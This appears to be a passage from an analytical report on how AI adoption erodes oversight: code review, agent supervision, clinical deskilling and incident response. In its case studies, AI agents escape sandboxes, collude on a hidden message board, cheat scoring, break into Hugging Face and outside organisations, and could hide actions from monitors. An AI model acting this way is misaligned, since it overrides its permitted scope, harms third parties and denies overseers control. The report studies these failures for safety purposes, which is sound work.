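Kroll and colleagues point out that large software companies already use a counter-gradient against the pressure to release products quickly. In site reliability engineering, a company decides in advance how much failure it will tolerate. If it wants a website to be available 99.9% of the time, it can accept about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Once it has used up this "error budget", it delays new features until the service is reliable again.

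The budget doesn't remove the conflict between speed and reliability, but managers have to settle much of it when they set the budget instead of arguing again at every release. Senior managers can often override the limit, but in a well-run system they must justify doing so in a written review. The arrangement works partly because outages cost the company money and customers notice them immediately. Kroll and colleagues expect that regulators will have to apply pressure when safety offers no such business advantage.

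The insurer could set a budget of 4 undetected errors a day, based on its original rate of 0.2% applied to 2,000 claims. With ten reviewers and an AI system that gets 1% of decisions wrong, the insurer could process only 720 claims a day. The reviewers would catch 3.2 of the 7.2 errors and leave 4 undetected. To process all 2,000 claims within the budget, the insurer would need either 50 reviewers or an AI system with an error rate of about 0.24%. It would also have to keep paying experienced people to check a random sample to know when it had exceeded the budget.

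## Measurements of delegation and review in organizations that use AI

Software companies keep a dated record of every change to their code, including who approved it and whether anyone commented. Researchers can therefore track one safety practice, code review, for years in organizations that have not had an accident. Several groups have done this while AI took over much of the programming. Hospitals have comparable records of how well doctors perform with and without AI.

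### A company that set out to double its output

Few organizations have documented a gradient as clearly as one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure productivity by the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the software, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the product.

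*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Researchers mainly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford analyzed the data, which the company supplied, but the company took no part in the analysis. They compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

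At the company He et al. studied, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. They attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46-fold, to AI, because part of the rise was common to the whole company. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase. The company's total pull request volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

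| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled about 310. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to 99. The number that got a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before, but this covered a much smaller share of the work. The insurer in the earlier example was in the same position when its ten reviewers had five times as many claims.

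Before the number of pull requests rose sharply, 90% of those that received a careful review with comments were finished within about 63 hours of the first work on them. In 2026, the same share took about 73 hours. The company kept up by sending less work through careful review, and late in the study it began to let AI approve some changes. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment.

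Rasmussen would have predicted a change in this direction, and AI review overtook human review within months of the email. But He and colleagues had no comparison company, so they cannot separate the effect of the target from that of better and cheaper review tools. They also did not measure what the AI reviewers caught. If the AI reviewers are good enough, the company may have replaced one defence with another that works as well.

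### What flat reverts can show

He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence about quality because review had become easier to pass. Better evidence comes from reverts, where a developer undoes a change already in the product, usually because it caused trouble. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests.

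The researchers also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written changes afterward. Within a week of such a change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix for the same part of the software than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so these developers seem simply to have been busier. Both results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because somebody would have noticed if reviewers had been approving code that broke the product.

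However, developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious fault, and developers find and revert half of them. The revert rate is 1%, and another 1% of changes have undiscovered faults. If the share of faulty changes then doubles to 4% and developers find and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes with undiscovered faults has tripled to 3%.

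Faults that crash the product are found quickly, but a security hole, or a mistake in a backup that nobody has needed yet, can go unnoticed for months, like the latent errors in Rasmussen's plants. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times while pull requests overall rose 1.8 times. The researchers had no records of incidents or reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones, and they say they can't rule out a decline in quality. The flat revert rate makes a sudden failure unlikely, but hidden faults could have built up slowly and produced the same figures.

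### Review in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and reviews, so outsiders can check whether this company was unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared AI projects at 224 organizations in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, and in the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on other changes.

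The amount of code nearly tripled while review comments per line fell by more than half, so the total number of comments stayed roughly the same. Reviewers in these projects, like those at the company, seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and gave each line less of it as the code grew. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. Human review fell most for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about 50% of changes to under 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

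Comments per line may exaggerate the decline, because AI can take more lines to do the same job. Bodkin and colleagues use these figures to argue for a new kind of audit and have no data on whether defects increased.

Other studies disagree about how closely people check AI's work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from people, although people merged them faster. He and colleagues found about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on others by the same developer in the same month. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), by contrast, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and contributors who had no ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. These results may be compatible, since reviewers can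 be warier of AI-written code than of other code and still have less time for each change, but they are a reason not to treat any one project's review rate as typical.

In a larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used public records and Microsoft's internal usage data to track more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer one year earlier. Research institutes at Wharton and in Chicago paid for part of the work. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool saved 180% more changes to their code but published only 30% more releases. The researchers attribute the gap to the stages that people still have to do, such as review, so the extra changes put pressure on reviewers.

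A manager who has paid for AI and sees nearly three times as many changes but less than a third more releases has an obvious reason to examine the steps in between. The company can hire more reviewers or review less. On average, the developers in this study were still held up by the bottleneck, while the company with the doubling target had begun to bypass it. Some of the extra code may also not have been worth releasing. New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps did not increase in any of them.

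### Users who approve less and interrupt more

Users can supervise an AI agent while it works as well as review its finished work. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, measured how users supervise an agent during its work in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, the agent asks permission before each action. Anthropic compared new and experienced users among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025.

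*The human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so the increase may not mean that supervision weakens with familiarity. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, gives an interruption rate of 5% for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users.

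Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by rejecting a step, and seldom needs to interrupt. Once the agent runs without these approvals, interrupting is the only way to stop it mid-task. More interruptions therefore suggest that people have changed how they supervise, rather than just stopped paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and stresses that experienced users don't interrupt much more often. The rise in interruptions is indeed small compared with the rise in automatic approval.

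How much users lose by switching off approval requests depends on how useful their approvals were. Resilient Cyber cites an approval rate of 93%. Users may approve that often because they check the requests properly and the agent is reliable, or because they click without reading. In the second case, they lose little by switching the requests off. Interruption counts have the same weakness, since they don't show whether users stopped the agent when it was doing something harmful.

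The comparison between new and experienced users also involves different people. Users who distrusted the agent may have given up before their 750th session, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody had changed. The Greek Courier's copy of the post, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some users may have been setting up the product the way they preferred. Anthropic also sells the agent to the users it studied. A study would be more informative if it followed the same users from their first session to their last and recorded what each interruption prevented.

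### What AI developers report about their own work

Anthropic has also published an index of how much of its own AI research and development it delegates. It reports that Claude "led" under 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures.

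Even if the index is only roughly right, the speed of the change matters. A review procedure that staff wrote in February was meant for a company where AI led almost no work, and six months later AI led a quarter of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint on development at Anthropic. He and colleagues found the same constraint at their company before it began routing work around reviewers.

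OpenAI publishes similar measures, including how often staff have to intervene in an agent's task. Bodkin and colleagues point out that an intervention may come from someone who understood the code and saw the mistake, or from someone who only saw that it didn't work and told the agent to try again. By Anthropic's definition, a person can approve Claude-led work without understanding the work. One OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, has written that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore", though this describes only one person's habits. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company has said what values of these measures would lead it to delegate less.

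### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

People who supervise AI may also lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing only examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

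The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Because the study only compared two periods, a different mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the fall.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

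| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The two studies addressed different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. This would reassure a hospital that plans to withdraw the software, but a hospital that keeps it needs doctors who can work without it when it fails. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

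The Norwegian trial could have missed a modest decline. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were somewhere between 0.76 and 1.12 times what they had been, so the odds could have fallen by almost a quarter. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady and the best doctors improved. But doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the records of six doctors and concluded that those who had trained with AI did better later. There is therefore one alarming result and several that point the other way, but most of those are small or hard to interpret.

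The evidence on programmers is more about learning skills than losing them. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Developers who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding bugs, and on average they didn't save a significant amount of time. Reviewers need these skills, so a company whose new staff learn this way could run short of good reviewers even if its experienced reviewers keep their skills.

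### Planting errors to see what reviewers miss

These studies measure pressures and changes in practice, but not how close an organization has come to losing control. When human review falls from 89% to 68%, the company may have moved toward its safety boundary, or it may have dropped reviews that rarely caught problems. The studies also can't test Rasmussen's prediction about counter-pressure, because none of them covers a period in which a company pushed review back up and then relaxed that pressure.

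A company could better estimate how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Someone outside the team adds known errors to ordinary work, records which ones reviewers catch, at what stage and how soon, and removes the rest before they reach customers. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors one year and 50% of equally difficult ones the next, review has become a weaker defence, regardless of any change in the number of reverts.

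The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find 30 real ones in the same month. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 50 of them (30 ÷ 0.6), and reviewers missed about 20. They missed more than that if the real errors are subtler.

If a company plants 50 errors a quarter in the work its reviewers check, and their true catch rate is 80%, the measured rate will usually fall between about 69% and 91%. One bad quarter is therefore weak evidence of a decline, and a slow decline may take a year or more to show. The errors have to stay equally hard, but they also have to keep changing or reviewers will learn to recognize them. They should include mistakes that AI typically makes. The company should test its AI and human reviewers both separately and together, in case they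 miss the same errors.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan and colleagues suggest directing an AI to sabotage research to see whether a company's oversight would catch it. Bodkin and colleagues think this proposal mainly tests automated oversight but could include human reviewers too. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies record, for each defect, whether a person had reviewed the work and when the defect was found. These records would show the time errors stay hidden, which Rasmussen wanted managers to reduce. But they would include only defects that somebody eventually finds, and people can disagree about what a defect is.

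Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts pick a piece of work at short notice and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the staff can't, the company would have to pause releases that depend on that work. A 99% chance of finding at least one failing project takes 17 randomly chosen audits if a quarter of the company's projects would fail, and 90 if only one in twenty would. Nobody has yet tried such audits at a leading AI developer.

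Planted errors could also slow marginal creep, because reviewers would regularly see what they had missed without anyone getting hurt. But a manager who saw a good catch rate could use up the margin by giving each reviewer more work, as with any visible margin. The catch rate also measures only one defence, so to judge how much margin is left, a company also has to know what a missed error can do and whether a later defence would stop it.

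## Case reports from AI developers and the responses to them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and a group of outside researchers published detailed accounts in August. OpenAI's account gives dates for what its staff noticed and how they responded, information that counts of reviews and comments don't provide.

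### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. It also switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use, because they would have hidden how much the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

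The agents could all install software packages through one internal service, which had internet access. Agents found ways to send requests through the service and leave one another messages on it. Staff and monitoring tools detected signs of trouble several times, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
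| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were still unaware of the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | The package service had crashed, and responders found signs of a takeover at administrator level | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on July 7 |
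| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

By July 8, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt service and started a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. They believed that the scoring software would also check how they had got the answers, though OpenAI's version did not, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the software worked.

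OpenAI knew none of this when Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. It contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found out the truth when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

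Responders knew about the message board in June, but the leaders in charge of the response in July did not. The leaders knew that agents had damaged a piece of software, but not that agents in separate tests were working together, so they repaired the software and restarted the tests. News of the message board seems to have stopped at a lower level of OpenAI than the captains' request for indicator lights did at Zeebrugge, which reached a manager who turned it down.

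OpenAI had monitoring software that might have helped. It reads the reasoning that models write out as they work and checks for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company used these monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the people who received an alert on June 27 let the run continue.

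OpenAI's account leaves it unclear who was responsible for containing the agents. Researchers ran the tests, a central system controlled network access, and on-call staff answered alerts. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Carlucci and colleagues had found the same lack of clarity in AI developers' published plans, and OpenAI's changes suggest that at least one company had this problem in practice.

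### The break-in on the six levels

An AcciMap must also include the levels above the company. California and the European Union had binding rules for AI developers, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. In June 2026 the US president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models before public release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Mother Jones reported that in January 2025 his administration had cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats.

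| Level | What the sources establish | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| National government | The federal scheme was voluntary and covered models before public release | A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release fell outside it |
| Regulators and associations | Developers had binding duties in California and the EU | No regulator had inspected this test environment |
| Company management | OpenAI had not extended its reasoning monitors to these tests, and leaders did not know about the message board | Competition made safeguards for internal tests a low priority |
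| Technical and operational management | Staff let the run continue on June 27 and restarted tests two days after finding the takeover | Staff treated the takeover as a software fault and did not expect agents to try again |
| Course of events | Agents shared methods, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Stopping the run on June 27 would have prevented the break-in |
| Equipment and surroundings | Many agents shared one package service, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Separate services would have kept agents from finding one another |

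The entries on the lower levels are the best supported, and they show how the test put pressure on the agents. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700)). Some of these tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI gave agents far more reasoning time than its customers get, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board. Reporting that a task could not be done earned no reward, so an agent with an impossible task had no acceptable way to finish. OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely or asking for clarification in such cases.

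Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. The instructions would show how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits, which matters for deciding whether to write better instructions or remove more of the agents' means of breaking them.

Competition is the least certain entry on the map. The Zeebrugge investigators had a memorandum to staff stating that sailing late was unacceptable, whereas OpenAI's report contains nothing comparable. According to the report, the controls on network access balanced security against usefulness because some work needed the internet, but every test environment involves that choice. A restart after two days is consistent with both a tight schedule and an honest belief that the repair had worked.

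Outside researchers could not settle the question. OpenAI set the scope of Wijk and colleagues' study and excluded the company's own investigation and most of the earlier warnings, so the entries on management rely on the company's account. The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment, apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers stand by their conclusions but say that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

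METR, where two of them work, has since described what a full inquiry would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this includes staff interviews, complete transcripts and access to the models. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. Barkett and colleagues also recommend the board as a model, because it is independent of both the industry and its regulator and publishes its findings in full.

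### Incidents that took months to report

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had reached outside systems during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the models had broken into three organizations and that the tests went back to April. If Anthropic discovered the problem only shortly before announcing it, the error had stayed hidden for about three months. The error was latent because a sandbox with unintended internet access works normally until an agent tries to leave it.

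Another case shows how slowly a company can report an incident upward after learning of it. In June, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a website for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, between ten days and six weeks later and at least ten weeks after the event. Biometric Update reported that a later government review found the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. But only the Australian authorities could check the website and decide whether to warn anyone, and they had no reason to check until OpenAI told them.

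The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that tens of thousands of incidents are under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, most with no known harm. These totals are weak evidence of whether agents were behaving worse in September than in June, because after a shock people look harder and count smaller departures as incidents. In Cook and Rasmussen's terms, the marginal boundary had moved inwards, so more events fell outside it.

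### Did practice loosen, or was it never strict?

Migration occurs only when people relax an earlier, stricter practice. The weeks before the break-in look a little like marginal creep. Agents crossed a limit in May and again in June, but the run continued, and even a takeover of the package service stopped the tests for only two days. However, the timeline in OpenAI's report begins in April 2026, so it doesn't show whether staff had once been stricter. OpenAI would have to publish how they handled similar alerts in 2024 or 2025 to show whether they used to stop runs for much less.

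The rival explanation is that adequate controls never existed. OpenAI writes that its monitoring of models' reasoning had historically focused on internal coding, with less attention to research tests. On this account, nobody had installed monitors on ExploitGym in the first place, so the incident reflects a gap in a young company's defences and tells us little about Rasmussen's gradients.

The safety boundary may also have moved while practice stayed the same. A sandbox that held earlier models could fail to contain a more capable one. In Rasmussen's diagram, the operating point would stay where it was, but the safety boundary would move closer to it. A company that guards only against loosening its rules would miss this danger. It has to tighten its controls with each more capable model to keep the same margin.

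The published evidence supports these last two explanations better than migration. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat "at the time", and it does not report relaxing any rule before the tests. Alerts may have become routine for the on-call staff, but a single decision on June 27 is not enough to show that they had.

OpenAI reviewed a training run that helped produce the research model and found that agents' attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent as training went on. In one case an agent copied the answer it was supposed to reconstruct and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. This resembles Rasmussen's account of a crew that keeps the shortcuts that save time. In this case, OpenAI measured the same practice repeatedly, and it shifted toward what was rewarded. The evidence is still limited, because OpenAI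 chose the run after the incident and knew what to look for. Its figures for unauthorized messages were also mixed, since the overall rate stayed fairly flat while serious cases rose.

Anthropic is a clearer example of a company relaxing a rule. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

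As Rasmussen's model predicts, a looser rule replaced a strict one, and the stated reason was competition. But Anthropic made the change openly and in one step, rather than through marginal creep. It is also unclear whether practice loosened with the rule. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, six months after giving up the pledge. A written promise may matter most when a pause would let a competitor get ahead, so this is a weak test, since the pause lasted only a few weeks and OpenAI had also paused training.

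### Neglect, misaligned models or a weak organization

Many security specialists saw the Hugging Face break-in as ordinary neglect. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance and warning signs that OpenAI missed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that the company failed to act on several of them. The dates support this charge. However, the agents also used flaws in the package service that its developer did not know about, so a company that had followed every standard precaution might still have had an escape, though it should have noticed sooner.

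Alignment researchers instead see a problem in the agents' behavior. The agents had no instruction to attack anyone, and some wrote that they were probably exceeding their task before going ahead. These researchers argue that if training rewards cheating, better sandboxes will not fix the cause, and more capable agents will find new ways out or learn to hide their reasoning. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

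OpenAI's experiments after the break-in complicate both positions. When OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and software from its commercial products, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Because the models were the same, this suggests that the organization's choices mattered a great deal. But if a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have done so, and one agent that finds a way out can tell the rest on a shared message board.

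The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle position. They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and argue that control methods known at the time would have prevented the break-in. They use "control" to mean restrictions and monitoring that limit what an agent can do, whatever its goals. But they do not think decades-old security practice is enough, because controls must improve as agents do. They want companies to be liable for their agents' actions, and they expect extra spending on control to achieve more than the same amount spent on alignment.

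Kapoor and Narayanan argue that several steps separate knowing about a safeguard from using it. Researchers have to develop better controls, somebody has to turn them into usable tools, and companies have to change so that staff adopt them. OpenAI's reasoning monitors illustrate the last step, since the company had already built them and used them elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

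This reading is closest to Rasmussen's because it focuses on why a safeguard was missing where people needed it. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute much of the problem to a "move fast and break things" attitude. Rasmussen would have looked for the budgets, deadlines and workloads that made that attitude advantageous, which nobody outside OpenAI has been able to examine. Alignment also fits his framework, since a model's tendency to cheat is part of the hazardous process that everyone else has to control. Developers can reduce that tendency and also build safeguards against it, just as a chemical company chooses a less reactive mixture and also installs a relief valve.

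### How long the corrections last

Cook and Rasmussen expected the marginal boundary to move inwards in a single step after a painful public accident and then creep outwards again. The inward step at OpenAI was large. The company paused training of the models it meant to release, moved staff to security and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and that the large run restarted on August 28.

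It also began to require reasoning monitors whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied on June 27, when responders needed a reason to stop the run. Before the *Challenger* launch, the burden at NASA had shifted in the opposite direction, from showing that the launch was safe to showing that it was unsafe.

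The new arrangements were tested in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In July, it had restarted its tests only two days after finding a more serious problem. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training. Internet access was still blocked when training restarted.

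*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. The company also gave up some revenue by doing so. Shelving a product is stronger evidence of counter-pressure than adopting a new policy, because competitors can take the customers.

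These decisions show a firmer response to incidents than in June and July, but they cover only a few months, during which the press, politicians and OpenAI's own staff were all watching. Rasmussen's model predicts creep when that attention fades. It could appear in how responders apply the 30-minute rule. If they get 20 severe alerts a week and one in 200 is real, they will see a real one about every ten weeks. Dismissing an alert will almost always be right, so they will learn to do it quickly. Creep could also appear in the exceptions OpenAI grants, case by case, to let some research work use a controlled internet service. Published quarterly figures for alerts dismissed, minutes spent on each and exceptions granted would reveal creep long before an accident did.

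Outsiders could collect such figures. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. METR and Redwood Research have already shown some of what evaluators can find. Their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, published on October 22, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organizations had not verified the repairs, which makes this open-loop control until somebody does.

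Government pressure has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-page White House accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors who review the audits and enforce repairs. All four layers depend on the company, although they resemble defence in depth. The company hires the auditor and appoints the committee, and there is no formal penalty for doing either badly. Rasmussen saw a similar problem in shipping, where shipowners influenced the classification societies that were meant to check their ships.

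Work on the accord continued in December, when officials and the companies met to set deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards by January 31, 2027. They "will aim to" hold the committee meetings by the same January date. So far there are appointments and deadlines, but no audit that could show whether a company's practice has changed.

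Other laws may give the accord more force than its text does. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign. A court could then ask why a developer had no auditor when its competitors did. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also opened an investigation of several AI companies. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents, so the investigation might uncover the budgets and deadlines that Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine.

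Binding counter-pressure from outside federal law is taking effect at different times. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, including by fining them. An Illinois law will require audits of AI developers from 2028, at least 17 months after the break-in. By then, developers will have replaced the models and probably much of the test environment. Auditors can tell whether a company's practice has loosened since 2026 only if it has kept its records of alerts, exceptions and stopped runs from the months when developers were being careful.
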